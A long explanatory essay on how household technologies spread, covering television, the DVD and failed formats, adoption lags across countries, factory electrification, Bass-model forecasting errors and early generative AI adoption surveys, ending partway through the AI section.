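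The wartime halt in production took three and a half of the twenty years, and the argument over lines probably took one or two. Most of the rest came before the 1939 launch, while engineers turned a laboratory demonstration into something people would want to watch.

Television took so long to catch on that Farnsworth lost most of the benefit of his invention. His key patents expired just as Americans began buying televisions, and his company had sold only a few thousand when he had to sell it in 1951.

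### From the LaserDisc to the DVD

The DVD player had a short wait before it spread, but a long one if we count earlier video discs. The LaserDisc reached American shops in 1978. According to Invention & Technology's *DVD Takes The Day*, its picture was twice as good as that of a VHS cassette, but the discs were 12 inches across. Unlike VCRs, LaserDisc players also couldn't record. In 1981 RCA introduced a rival, the Capacitance Electronic Disc, which players read with a needle, like a gramophone record. Several companies later tried five-inch video discs, but one of these formats, CD Video, held only five minutes of video.

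Better video compression arrived in November 1994 and made it practical to put a whole film on a five-inch disc. Toshiba and the film studio Warner Brothers were soon developing one version, while Sony worked with Philips on an incompatible one and enlisted computer companies such as Apple and Microsoft. The two sides asked IBM to lead a committee to settle the matter, and after months of pressure they announced a common format in November 1995. The studios and manufacturers then spent another year agreeing on how to stop people copying films.

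The first DVD players went on sale in early 1997, a little over two years after the improvement in compression. According to the trade magazine TWICE, some people still expected the DVD to fail as the LaserDisc had, and Warner threatened to stop releasing films on DVD unless the industry put more effort into marketing.

The same industry failed to agree on a high-definition successor. Toshiba backed HD-DVD, while Sony and many others backed Blu-ray, and both formats went on sale in 2006. Invention & Technology says sales of both suffered because buyers didn't want to be left with an obsolete player. Toshiba abandoned HD-DVD in early 2008.

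The contrast suggests that the 1995 agreement helped the DVD, although Blu-ray also offered a smaller improvement on what people already had.

### Products that never took off

By the time RCA dropped the CED in 1984, it had sold about half a million players, so at most about 0.6% of the roughly 85 million US households had one. That is well below the 1.7% at which the post-war products Golder and Tellis studied typically took off. The CED had been on sale for only three years, half the average time those products took to reach takeoff, so low sales alone didn't show that it would fail. But VCR sales had already taken off, and people who wanted to watch films at home had little reason to buy a player that couldn't record.

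Divx, backed by the electronics retailer Circuit City, was a system for renting films on special DVDs. Customers paid $4.99 to unlock a film for 48 hours. The discs did not work in ordinary DVD players, so customers needed a Divx player. Circuit City closed the system in June 1999, about a year after the first players went on sale. Divx failed while the DVD was succeeding with much the same technology.

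The failure of 3D television is harder to measure. Manufacturers began promoting it heavily in 2010, and the last major makers, LG and Sony, dropped it in 2017. The sets also worked as ordinary televisions, so a count of households with a 3D set would include many that just wanted a good television.

It is often unclear why a product failed. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Case study definitions* lists five root causes: a lack of demand, poor performance, missing complements, a position hard to defend against competitors, and regulation. For example, few people wanted 3D television and there was little to watch in 3D, and each problem made the other worse.

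No reliable figure exists for the share of new household products that never take off. In 1997 Stevens and Burley estimated that one in 3,000 ideas for new products becomes a commercial success, but most of those ideas never reach a shop. Trade associations often don't collect figures on a product until its sales are substantial, so many products that go on sale and fail leave no record. Kohli and colleagues left failures out of their study partly for this reason.

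Bayus and colleagues also studied only successes. To test whether this biased their results, they divided the innovations by time to takeoff and size of takeoff, and their conclusions held. But comparing slow successes with fast ones can't show how either group differs from failures.

Whether a product looks like a failure also depends on when it is studied. Bayus and colleagues point out that a researcher in 1925 would have classed the electric vacuum cleaner as a failure, because it had been on sale since 1911 and still sold very little.

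### Why an average over successes is too short

Even if every product eventually succeeds, researchers who look too early will underestimate the average wait. In the list from Bayus and colleagues, the 15 innovations that went on sale after 1945 took an average of 8.8 years to take off. If someone had checked each one ten years after launch and averaged only those that had taken off by then, they would have left out magnetic recording tape, the heat pump and the computer printer, and the average would have been 6.3 years. Like the popular charts of adoption, this error probably exaggerates how much faster recent products have been.

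Failures make the problem much worse. If 100 new products go on sale, and 40 take off after an average of six years while the other 60 never do, the average wait among the successes is six years. The average for all 100 has no finite value, because 60 of the waits never end.

We can still calculate how long the average product waits within a fixed period, such as the first 20 years. If a share s of products take off, all within those 20 years and after an average wait of m years, the answer is s × m + (1 − s) × 20. For the imaginary products, that is 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 20, or 14.4 years. Nobody knows the true value of s, so the table gives the result for several values.

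| Share of products that take off | Average wait among successes | Average wait among all products, in the first 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 years | 6 years |
| 75% | 6 years | 9.5 years |
| 50% | 6 years | 13 years |
| 25% | 6 years | 16.5 years |
| 10% | 6 years | 18.6 years |

The longer a product goes without taking off, the lower its chance of success also becomes. Of the 15 post-war innovations, 12 took off within ten years. If half of all new products eventually succeed, and the same share of those successes take off within ten years, then out of 100 products, 40 take off within ten years, 10 take off later and 50 never do. Of the 60 that have not taken off after ten years, 10 will eventually succeed, so the chance of success has fallen from one in two to one in six.

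Successful products used to take longer to take off, so a slow start was a less discouraging sign. Nine of the 15 innovations first sold before 1946 took more than 14 years. If we again assume that half of all products succeed, one that had not taken off after 14 years, like the vacuum cleaner in 1925, had a three in eight chance of eventually doing so.

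## When most people have a technology, how much has changed?

A household that makes one telephone call a month adds as much to penetration as one that makes ten a day. Penetration is therefore a poor measure of how much a technology has changed people's lives or work, and we also need to know its intensity of use.

*Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, 2006) covers about 115 technologies in more than 150 countries over two centuries. Where possible, its data measure how much people used a technology rather than how many people used it. For example, the measure for payment cards is transactions per person rather than the share of people with a card, and the measure for aircraft is the kilometres that passengers flew. Such figures combine penetration with intensity. An average of 1.8 calls per person per day could mean that 90% of people make two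 calls each or that 45% make four.

Countries differ widely on these measures. In 1960, Americans flew 400 times as many kilometres per person as people in China. They also had 400 times as many cars per person as people in India. In 2000 they still had about 50 times as many, although their incomes were only about 20 times as high. France took 45 years to reach the number of telephones per person that the United States had in 1910. Brazil took 65 years and India 90.

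### Why use doesn't follow a logistic curve

The share of households with a car can't go above 100%, but families can buy a second car, and they can drive further as they get richer or as roads improve. A logistic curve needs a fixed ceiling, which ownership has, at least roughly, but the ceiling on use keeps rising.

Comin and colleagues tried to fit a logistic curve to 5,700 series, each covering one technology in one country. In 23% of them, the data had too little bend to fit one. Many of the other fits made no sense. For 210 series, the curve implied that the country had started using the technology before it was invented. For another 14, covering technologies with no clear invention date, it put first use before 1000 BC.

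In total, they judged that the logistic curve described 3,507 of the series badly, or about 62%. They included 1,171 of those because the technology, such as electricity or air travel, seemed to have a moving ceiling, which they decided for each technology as a whole rather than by testing each series. If those series are not counted as poor fits, the share falls to 41%, which is still high for a formula that usually fits ownership well.

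### How one curve gives both a lag and an intensity

On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances mean equal percentage changes, the curve of use per person still tends to rise steeply at first and then gradually straighten out. The curves for different countries look like copies of one curve, shifted sideways or up and down. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) used the sideways shift to estimate each country's adoption lag, the number of years between a technology's invention and its first use there. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) also used the vertical shift, as a measure of how intensively each country uses a technology.

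Suppose, for simplicity, that use of a technology grows in proportion to the number of years since it arrived. Country A gets the technology in 1900. Country B gets it in 1940 and then uses it just as intensively. Country C gets it in 1900 but uses it a fifth as much as A.

| Country | Year of arrival | Use in 1950 | Use in 1960 | Use in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1900 | 50 | 60 | 100 |
| B | 1940 | 10 | 20 | 60 |
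| C | 1900 | 10 | 12 | 20 |

In 1950, B and C have the same level of use, so we can't tell from that year alone which country started late and which uses the technology less. By 1960, use has doubled in B but risen by only 20% in C. If use is proportional to the time since the technology arrived, it can double in the ten years after 1950 only if the technology arrived ten years before. We can therefore work out the lag from how quickly growth slows, and then use the lag and the height of the curve to work out the intensity. B slowly catches up with A, while C stays at a fifth of A's level.

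The real estimates also allow for growth in incomes and for a long-run trend in each technology. The method can date a technology's arrival even when the records start later. Comin and Hobijn estimated that steam and motor ships arrived in the United States in 1813, which was 25 years after the first American steamboat patent. They estimated 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria.

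The method works only if the data include some of the early, bending part of the curve. Comin and Hobijn discarded about a third of their estimates, mostly because these put a technology's arrival more than ten years before its invention. The method also assumes that the curve bends the same way everywhere. When Comin and Mestieri dropped this assumption, they found no statistically significant difference from the standard bend in 94% of cases. This supports the assumption, although short or noisy series could hide real differences.

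### Shorter lags and wider gaps in use

Comin and Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found an average adoption lag of 47 years, or 45 in the version published in 2010. Lags varied more between technologies than between countries. Newer technologies had shorter lags throughout the two centuries they studied, so this pattern began long before computers or modern globalisation. Japan sharply reduced its lags as it became richer from the late nineteenth century, and the fast-growing economies of East Asia later did the same. Differences in lags seemed to account for at least a quarter of the differences in income between countries.

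Average income in Western countries rose from 1.9 times the average elsewhere in 1820 to 7.2 times in 2000, even though the lags got shorter. If lags were the only difference, poor countries should have been catching up. Comin and Mestieri set out to explain the widening gap with data on 25 technologies in 139 countries. The table gives the values their trend lines imply for technologies invented in three years. Their "Western" group includes Japan.

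| Year of invention | Lag in Western countries | Lag elsewhere | Intensity elsewhere, relative to Western countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1820 | 37 years | 79 years | 55% |
| 1900 | 20 years | 34 years | 37% |
| 1970 | 12 years | 16 years | 26% |

The gap in arrival times shrank from about 42 years to four, while the gap in use grew. Comin and Mestieri put both trends into a model of economic growth, and in the model the income gap between Western and other countries grew by a factor of 2.9 between 1820 and 2000. The actual gap grew by a factor of 3.9, so they attribute about 75% of the increase to diffusion. Much of the effect came from late arrival in the nineteenth century and from less intensive use in the twentieth.

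This result depends on the model's assumption that using more technology makes a country more productive. Comin and Mestieri don't try to explain why poor countries used new technologies less. Bad roads, scarce credit or political obstacles could reduce the use of lorries, for example, and some of these would also keep a country poor in other ways. The calculation shows that differences in technology use are large enough to account for most of the growing gap in incomes, but just putting more machines in poor countries might not close it.

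The trend in intensity is also much less regular than it appears in the table. Across all the countries in the data, average intensity relative to the West was 83% for spinning machinery, invented in 1779, and 27% for cars, invented in 1885, but 55% for personal computers and 47% for the internet. The largest gaps are mostly in machines from the decades around 1900, such as cars, tractors and harvesters, so the gap may have stopped widening some time ago.

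### Is the gap in use now closing?

The *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* (2026), from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, concludes that the gap in intensity of use first widened and is now narrowing. It draws on a WIPO working paper by Fink and colleagues, who applied the same method to 31 technologies, adding solar and wind power, electric cars and three generations of mobile network. They report that adoption lags fell from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000, and that developing economies use technologies at 53% of the intensity of advanced ones.

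Neither the 15 years nor the 53% quite matches the paper's detailed results. The only technologies on its list invented after 2000 are 3G and 4G networks, with average lags of seven and two years, respectively. Fifteen years is closer to the average for everything on the list invented since 1950, which is about 17. The 53% appears to include the advanced economies, which the method sets at 100% on average. Without them, the figure for developing economies would be about 43%. Comin and Mestieri's 47% average for non-Western countries has the same problem and would fall to about 36% if corrected.

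The evidence that the gap is closing is weaker still. Fink and colleagues found that, for technologies invented before 1990, the intensity of use in developing economies relative to advanced ones fell by about 0.3% with each later year of invention. For technologies invented after 1990, it rose by about 1.2%. But the second group contains only the three mobile networks, and the researchers measured their use by counting everyone who lives within reach of a signal, whether or not they own a phone.

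Network coverage can't exceed 100% of the population, so poorer countries can catch up on coverage even if they use the networks far less. The paper puts the intensity of 4G at 135% of the advanced level. This presumably reflects the adjustment for income, since a poor country with nearly full coverage has far more coverage than its income would predict. When Fink and colleagues measured mobile phones directly, average intensity was only 43%. Access to 5G is also still very unequal. WIPO reports that 12% of Africans had access in 2023, compared with 74% of Europeans.

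Comin and colleagues had already found in 2006 that poorer countries were catching up in 91% of technologies, typically closing half the gap in 19 years, and that they caught up faster in newer ones. This is compatible with a lasting gap in intensity, because a country that starts late closes much of the gap in its first years of rapid growth, as country B did in the example, but may still level off well below the leaders. The United States had about 1,100 times as many mobile phones per person as China in 1990, but only seven times as many in 2000.

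### What electric motors did for factories

Even a measure of use can miss how much change a technology has brought. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David used the electrification of American factories to explain why computers seemed to be raising productivity so little.

A steam-powered factory usually had one large engine, which drove all the machines through shafts and belts. According to History News Network, the machines therefore all ran at the same speed, and owners built the factory on several floors to keep everything close to the engine. A machine's position depended more on the shafts than on the order of the work.

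The light bulb dates from 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by about 1881. But around 1900, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and 3% of homes had electric lighting, according to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, a commentary on David's work. David estimated that both shares took roughly two more decades to reach 50%. Electrification did little for manufacturing productivity until the early 1920s, forty years after the first power stations.

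At first, many factories replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but kept the shafts and belts. In *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, Buteau summarizes David's argument that this saved very little. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor. Without heavy overhead shafts, owners could put up lighter, single-storey buildings and arrange the machines in the order of the work.

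Factories took decades to give each machine its own electric motor, Newport notes in *On the Dynamo and Email*, though the change looks obvious in hindsight. One likely reason is that an owner whose steam-era building was still sound would have had to write off much of its value to get the full benefit of electricity. The share of factory power from electric motors couldn't show this change, because one motor turning the old shafts counted the same as fifty motors with the same total power, each driving its own machine.

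The timing alone doesn't prove that rebuilding was the cause. Electricity supplied less than half of factory power until about 1920, so national productivity would have responded late even if every factory had gained from electricity as soon as it switched. A better test would compare factories that put a motor on each machine with similar ones that kept their shafts. If David is right, the second group should have gained little from electricity while it kept them.

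### Computers and the missing productivity

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) reports that growth in American output per hour slowed as computers spread through offices, from about 3.1% a year between 1950 and 1972 to 1.3% between 1972 and 1988 and 0.8% between 1988 and 1996.

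David thought that computers, like electric motors, would not raise productivity much without many other changes, including new skills, new ways of organising firms and new regulations. He expected these changes to take "decades, rather than years". When he first made the argument in 1990, the microprocessor was about twenty years old, about as old as the power station was in 1900. Jovanovic and Rousseau later found that firms adopted information technology more slowly than electricity, which also suggests that the gains would take a long time.

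David discusses a simpler explanation from the economist Daniel Sichel, which is that computers were still too small a part of the economy to matter much. Between 1987 and 1993, business hardware grew by about 17% a year and software by about 15%, but their earnings were only about 0.9% and 0.7% of national output. Multiplying each growth rate by its share and adding the results gives a contribution to economic growth of about 0.26 percentage points a year. The contribution could be this small even if firms were using computers well.

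David replied that this doesn't explain why productivity growth had collapsed, but his own theory has trouble explaining that too. A delay in the benefits of computers would explain why they didn't speed up growth, but not why growth fell below its earlier rate. He argued that the transition itself reduced measured growth, because firms scrapped old equipment and skills and spent money on failed experiments, and because official statistics missed some of the value of new products. These effects may have held back growth in the 1980s and 1990s, but they are a less convincing explanation for a slowdown that began by the early 1970s, about a decade before sales of personal computers took off.

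Productivity growth then recovered in the late 1990s, to around 2% a year. David had expected a recovery, but he did not claim this one as proof, since many economists thought it might be temporary. The faster growth lasted only about a decade. If computers had followed electricity's timetable exactly, the gains would have begun around 2010, forty years after the microprocessor, when this recovery was already over.

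David's theory is hard to test because it doesn't specify when productivity should rise. A rise would fit the theory, but so would no rise, since firms might still be reorganising. David also said that the gains were not guaranteed. His history of the electric motor does show that a technology can supply half the power in an industry before it has had most of its effect, but we can't tell from it how long another technology will take to bring gains, or whether it will bring them at all.

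### What a DVD player changed

Someone who bought a DVD player in 1997 could connect it to the television and watch a film that evening, without altering the house or getting any training. For a product like this, the rise in ownership is a fairly good guide to when the benefits arrived.

The benefits were also modest. Most buyers already had a VCR, so they got a better picture and no longer had to rewind the tape, but they spent the evening in much the same way. A product that needs so few other changes often causes few as well. Television is an important exception, because it went on to fill hours of people's days.

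A family that bought a DVD player in 2006 got about as much from it as one that bought a player in 1997, apart from having more films to choose from. But a manufacturer who bought electric motors in 1920 could get far more from them than one who bought them in 1900, because by 1920 he could build a factory designed to use them.

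## How well does the early part of an adoption curve predict the rest?

The first years of an adoption curve show fairly well how fast a technology is spreading but predict poorly how far it will spread. Forecasters usually need both estimates early. Vartanova, Selling and colleagues (*Predicting consumer-technology ownership without a diffusion history*, 2026) point out that firms and governments make important decisions about a new product before it has any reliable sales record.

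### The Bass model

Many forecasts start from the Bass model, which the marketing scholar Frank Bass published in 1969. Each eventual adopter who hasn't bought yet has a chance of p + qF of buying now, where p stands for independent purchases, q for imitation and F for the share who have already bought. Only the remaining 1 − F can still adopt, so F grows at this rate:

dF/dt = (1 − F)(p + qF)

Penetration is F multiplied by the ceiling, L. If p is zero, the result is the logistic curve, with q as its steepness.

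If p is 0.01 and q is 0.4, a little over 1% of the eventual adopters buy the product in its first year. Once half of them have bought it, each of the others buys at a rate of 0.21 a year, of which 0.01 comes from p and 0.20 from imitation. New purchases peak after nine years, when slightly under half of the eventual adopters have bought.

*Product Adoption and Diffusion*, a set of course notes, gives typical values from a 2007 review of the research. Average values of p range from 0.0007 to 0.03, while those of q range only from 0.38 to 0.53. The average ceiling is 52% in developed countries and 17% in developing ones. Sales take 16 years to peak in developed countries and 19 in developing ones. A high q doesn't prove that people imitated one another, since falling prices can produce much the same curve.

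In *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969), Bass tested his model on eleven household products and found that it predicted the size and date of peak sales well. He also used it to make a long-range forecast for colour television. The eleven tests used historical data, so they were easier than forecasting a peak that hasn't happened yet. According to the course notes, the model needs data that include the sales peak to give stable estimates, and by then it is no longer needed.

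### Two ceilings that fit the same data

Suppose surveys find a new product in 2% of households in one year, 4% two years later and 8% two years after that. One forecaster expects it to level off at 30% of households, and another expects 90%. The table shows the logistic curve for each ceiling that passes through the first and last survey figures.

| Year | Ceiling of 30% | Ceiling of 90% |
|---|---|---|
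| 0 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 4.2% | 4.0% |
| 4 | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| 6 | 13.5% | 15.1% |
| 8 | 19.5% | 26.6% |
| 12 | 27.1% | 57.8% |
| 20 | 29.9% | 87.4% |

Both curves fit the early readings almost equally well. In year 2 they are less than 0.2 percentage points apart, while a survey of 1,000 households has a margin of error of more than one point at that level of adoption. Even in year 6 the gap is too small for such a survey to detect reliably. The gap is obvious by year 8, but if the ceiling is 30%, growth is already slowing by then.

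The ceiling affects growth only through the room left below it. At 2% penetration, that room is 93% of a 30% ceiling and 98% of a 90% ceiling. The two curves are also similarly steep, at 0.41 and 0.36, so the product grows at nearly the same rate in either case.

Letting a computer choose the ceiling doesn't solve the problem, because a small change in one reading can change the result a lot. The logistic curve through all three points would have a ceiling of 46% if the middle reading were 4.1%, but 19% if it were 4.3%. With a reading of exactly 4%, penetration doubles every two years without slowing, so no logistic curve passes through all three points.

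### Ceilings just above the last reading

With real data, the estimated ceiling is often close to the last penetration figure the forecaster has. The table shows this for television, giving the ceilings of logistic curves that each pass through three equally spaced readings from its household series.

| Readings used | Last reading | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1950, 1953, 1956 | 71.8% | 77% |
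| 1950, 1955, 1960 | 87.1% | 88% |
| 1955, 1960, 1965 | 92.6% | 94% |

Someone using this method in January 1956 would have concluded that television would stop at 77% of households. It passed that level within two years and eventually reached about 98%.

Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997), in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, tracked how Bass model estimates for twelve innovations changed as later data were added. Each 10% rise in observed penetration raised the estimated ceiling on adoption by about 5%, lowered q (the imitation coefficient) by about 10% and raised p (the innovation coefficient) by about 15%. Simulated products that followed the model exactly, apart from random noise, showed changes of about the same size. In realistic conditions, the estimated ceiling could be 20% too low, p 20% too low and q 30% too high.

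If all three errors affected a product with a true ceiling of 50%, a p of 0.01 and a q of 0.4, the forecaster would estimate a ceiling of 40%, a p of 0.008 and a q of 0.52, and would predict a peak after 7.9 years instead of nine. In *Problems in Predicting New Product Growth for Consumer Durables*, Heeler and Hustad (1980) had already found that the model systematically underestimated the time to peak sales when they applied it internationally. Its estimates were also unstable with limited data.

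Better statistical methods can at least show how uncertain the estimates are. Srinivasan and Mason (1986), in *Nonlinear Least Squares Estimation of New Product Diffusion Models*, found that an earlier method seriously understated the uncertainty because it allowed only for sampling error and not for other errors, such as those from leaving out advertising and price. Their own method gave valid margins of error but predicted only about as well as the earlier one.

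A more flexible curve doesn't necessarily help either. When Van den Bulte and Lilien added parameters to the model for six innovations, the estimates changed even more as new data came in. In *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates*, Bemmaor and Lee (2002) found that the estimates changed in opposite directions depending on whether the curve was skewed towards early or late adoption. A forecaster therefore can't correct the estimates by raising every ceiling by 20%.

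### How long a forecaster has to wait

The Bass model of adoption can be fitted to as few as four observations (Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn, *The Bass Model*), but reliably estimating the eventual number of adopters takes much longer. *The Limits to Learning a Diffusion Model* (Baek, Farias and colleagues, 2020) proves that when imitation drives adoption, this number can't be estimated reliably from a product's own data until at least two thirds of the way to the peak in new adoptions.

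One mathematical proof shows that a forecaster must observe at least roughly N^(2/3) adoptions to estimate an eventual total of N adopters. For a million eventual adopters, that is about 10,000. If a product starts with one adopter and grows by a constant percentage, it takes two thirds as long to reach 10,000 adopters as to reach a million. The wait can be shorter if many people adopt without being influenced by others.

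This is a best case, because the proof assumes that the forecaster sees every adoption as it happens and already knows q and the initial rate of independent adoption (p multiplied by N). Annual household surveys contain much less information. Baek and colleagues found the same difficulty in sales data from Amazon and in the spread of COVID-19, which follows similar equations. In their model, the size of the eventual population was hard to estimate, although the strength of imitation was easy to estimate.

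Forecasts based on early adoption can be far off. *Accelerating the Adoption of Residential Solar Power Systems* (2026) fitted a Bass model to early installations of home solar panels and used it to predict the number in later quarters. The predictions were wrong by 47% on average, which the study attributes to the data not yet having an S-shape. A model of how households decide whether to install now or later was wrong by 16%.

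### Borrowing from similar products

Forecasters can supplement early sales with other data. Lilien and colleagues recommend setting the ceiling separately, for example by asking people whether they intend to buy, and using early sales to estimate only p and q. But Vartanova and colleagues note that such surveys overestimate how many people buy.

Forecasters can also estimate p and q before launch. According to *The Bass Model In Action*, the US Department of Energy surveyed home builders in 1980 to choose values for solar batteries. The department concluded that word of mouth would be too weak and postponed a wide introduction until the technology improved. We can't check whether the forecast was right, because it changed the plan.

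The most common remedy is to borrow the curve of a similar product that has already spread. The VCR and CD player would have been good choices for the DVD player, since all three took four to six years to go from 10% to 50% of households, according to Woo and Magee's figures. The personal computer, which took 14 years, would have given a much worse forecast.

Vartanova and colleagues point out that forecasters have no clear rules for choosing a similar product to compare with, and that a genuinely new product may not have one. Most records are of products that succeeded, so Lilien and colleagues recommend including the chance of failure in the forecast.

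Averaging over many products makes the forecast less dependent on the choice of any one product. *A Meta-analysis of Applications of Diffusion Models* (Sultan, Farley and Lehmann, 1990) collected 213 applications from 15 articles and combined their results with data on a new product. Such a Bayesian forecast relies mostly on the past average at first, then gives more weight to the new product's own sales as they accumulate. This helps, but errors remain large. Kohli and colleagues' Bayesian forecasts had an average error of 26% even after including incubation time.

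Forecasters can also combine data from several countries. Meade presents this as a way to compensate for short sales records and illustrates it with digital mobile phones in eight countries, including Norway, Hungary and Turkey.

*Cold-Start Forecasting of New Product Life-Cycles via Conditional Diffusion Models* (2026) forecasts a new product's adoption by combining the adoption paths of similar products with a few early observations. In a test on the adoption of AI language models, it improved on the Bass model. But the test used five days of data to predict the next five, which is much easier than predicting household ownership ten years ahead.

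Vartanova and colleagues tried to predict ownership without sales history. American adults rated 65 consumer technologies on qualities such as usefulness, enjoyment and ease of use. The researchers left out each technology in turn, fitted a model to the others and predicted what share of people owned the missing one. The average error was 12.0 percentage points, compared with 14.4 for a model that used only the number of years since launch.

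Ratings from two AI models reduced the error to 7.1 and 7.5 points, though the models may have rated some products more highly because they already knew those products had succeeded. Neither set of ratings predicted the change in ownership between 2022 and 2025 any better than assuming no change. The method may therefore help predict the level of ownership a product will reach, but it doesn't show when.

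### Forecasts for the VCR, DVD and digital television

In the early 1980s, an executive at JVC, which developed VHS, predicted that VCRs would reach 70% penetration in many countries. Many people dismissed the forecast, but by 1992 VCRs were in 75% of American homes with television. But one successful forecast is weak evidence of skill, because people are more likely to remember a bold prediction that came true than one that failed.

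*How Are DVDs Doing?* has a longer list of industry forecasts for the DVD, from 1995 onwards. Its American shipment figures closely match the trade body's. The table compares some of the forecasts with what happened.

| Forecaster and year | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers' trade body, 1997 | 1 million DVD players in the US in 1998 | 1.1 million shipped |
| Time Warner, 1996 | 10 million players in the US by 2002 | 43.7 million shipped |
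| Forrester Research, 1997 | Players in 5% of US homes in 2002 | About 44% |
| Paul Kagan, 1997 | Players in 43% of US homes in 2006 | 81% |
| Jon Peddie, 2000 | Almost 20 million players sold in the US in 2004 | 20 million or 37 million, depending on the definition |
| IDC, 1997 | 10 million DVD computer drives sold in 1997 | About 330,000 shipped |
| Intel, 1997 | 70 million DVD computer drives by 1999 | About 26 million |
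| Pioneer, 1996 | 4 million DVD-Audio players by 2000 | Launch still delayed in January 2000 |

Forecasts one or two years ahead were mostly better. At the end of 1999, according to Widescreen Review, a Toshiba executive estimated that the industry would ship 3.8 to 4 million players that year. It shipped 4.02 million. But IDC's forecast for computer drives was about thirty times too high even in its first year.

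The errors also went in both directions. Several forecasters expected far too few DVD players in homes and far too many DVD drives in computers. Correcting every forecast on the assumption that experts are too optimistic, or too cautious, would have improved one set and made the other worse.

In 1996 Pioneer expected 11 million DVD-Video players by 2000, along with 4 million players for DVD-Audio, a high-quality music format. Americans alone had received 13.9 million DVD-Video players by the end of 2000, but DVD-Audio was a disappointment. It appeared "with little fanfare" at a trade show in January 2000 because its launch had been delayed, according to Widescreen Review's *Pioneer's HD-DVD Prototype Highlights CES 2000* (2000). Stereophile's *Super Audio CD* blamed what it called a fiasco on the number of parties involved, including record companies that wanted watermarks in the recordings.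 No early adoption curve could have revealed these problems, because DVD-Audio had no sales yet.

Early sales of digital television looked excellent. In May 2000 the Consumer Electronics Association projected that it would sell more units in its first three years than colour television or the VCR had. But only 28% of owners said the choice of programmes met their expectations. HDTV Magazine (2000) reports that the association therefore gave three forecasts for 2006. Digital television would reach 50% of homes if broadcasters moved quickly and offered plenty of digital programmes, no more than 30% if they delayed, and only 15% if they pushed to change the technical standard.

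Around 2005, fewer than 3% of American homes could receive digital broadcasts through an aerial, according to TV Tech's *Transitions*. That percentage can't be compared directly with the association's, which counted monitors as well as sets with a digital tuner, so it doesn't show that all three forecasts failed. Still, the association was right to make its forecast depend on programmes, an essential complement that early sales figures didn't measure.

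The television analyst Mark Schubin had long been more cautious and thought the whole transition might not finish until 2018. He pointed to earlier changes that took decades, such as stereo television, which began in 1984 and had reached only 73% of homes by 2005. Yet the same article reports that DVD players were in 75% of homes eight years after their launch. A forecaster can support a slow or a fast forecast by choosing different past cases.

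### What to report with a forecast

A careful forecaster gives a range of ceilings, names the past products used for comparison (the reference class) and says when the count begins. The DVD player shows why these details matter. By the end of 1999, manufacturers had shipped 5.3 players for every hundred American homes. The table starts from that figure and gives the share of homes that a forecaster might have expected to have a player at the end of 2006. The VCR column uses a 10–90 time of 9.5 years, and the television column uses 7.5 years, the shortest estimate for television.

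| Ceiling | At the VCR's speed | At television's speed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18% | 19% |
| 50% | 38% | 44% |
| 90% | 55% | 71% |

The choice of ceiling affects the forecast more than the choice of past product, but all six forecasts were below the actual figure of about 81%. A forecast based on the DVD player's own early growth would have been too high. With a ceiling of 90%, the rise in shipments during 1999 implies a logistic growth rate (k) of about 1.4 per year, at which adoption would take just over three years to go from 10% to 90% of the ceiling. It actually took about five or six years, assuming a ceiling of 88%, which was slower than the early trend implied but faster than the past products.

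The starting date can matter even more than the ceiling. The table begins at the end of 1999, when the DVD player already had several million buyers. TV Tech dates Sony's first home VCR to 1971 and its second launch to 1975, and VCRs reached 10% of American homes in 1983, so they took either 12 or 8 years. A forecaster who applied those figures to the DVD player's 1997 launch would have expected it to reach 10% in 2009 or 2005, but it did so by 2000.

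Stating these assumptions makes the forecast easier to correct. Once more than 50% of homes had DVD players, anyone using the table could have ruled out the two lower ceilings. The table also assumes the product has taken off, which was reasonable for the DVD player at the end of 1999 but not for DVD-Audio.

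## How fast has generative AI spread compared with the computer and the internet?

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio or video on request. About 40% of working-age Americans were using it within two years of the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The internet took about five years to reach that share and the personal computer about twelve, counting from the launch dates the researchers chose. AI gained almost all of this lead in its first two years. Since then it has spread at about the same pace as television and the internet did at the same stage.

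### The survey behind the 39%

The usual source is *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024). The three economists added questions about AI to the Real-Time Population Survey, a national online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64. They collected just over 10,000 responses in August and November 2024, and 39% of respondents used generative AI at work or elsewhere.

The survey first defined generative AI and gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney as examples. About a quarter of respondents had never heard of it and skipped the remaining questions. Employed people then answered "Do you use Generative AI for your job?", and a second question covered use outside work. Bick and colleagues modelled the wording on a government survey that first asked about computers in 1984, so their comparison is fairer than those in most popular charts.

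The respondents belong to a commercial panel that people join online, and they may be more enthusiastic about technology than other Americans. Bick and colleagues weighted the answers to match government figures on age, education and employment, but this weighting can't correct for enthusiasm. A Pew survey is a better check because it sampled home addresses and included people without internet access. In February 2024, it found that 27% of adults under 65 had used ChatGPT, compared with 29% in the online survey later that year.

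The researchers have repeated the survey every quarter. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, put the share at 61.8% in the second quarter of 2026. The same series now gives 44.6% for August 2024, although the St. Louis Fed's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024) originally gave 39.4%. The notes to the series don't explain the revision, which is larger than the growth over the following six months. Comparing the original 39.4% with the latest 61.8% therefore overstates the growth by about five percentage points.

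### Three launch dates and some alternatives

Bick and colleagues measure each technology's spread from its first mass-market version, and they chose the starting dates partly by asking ChatGPT. The dates are August 1981 for the computer, when IBM released its PC; April 1995 for the internet, when the US government opened the network to commercial traffic; and the release of ChatGPT for generative AI.

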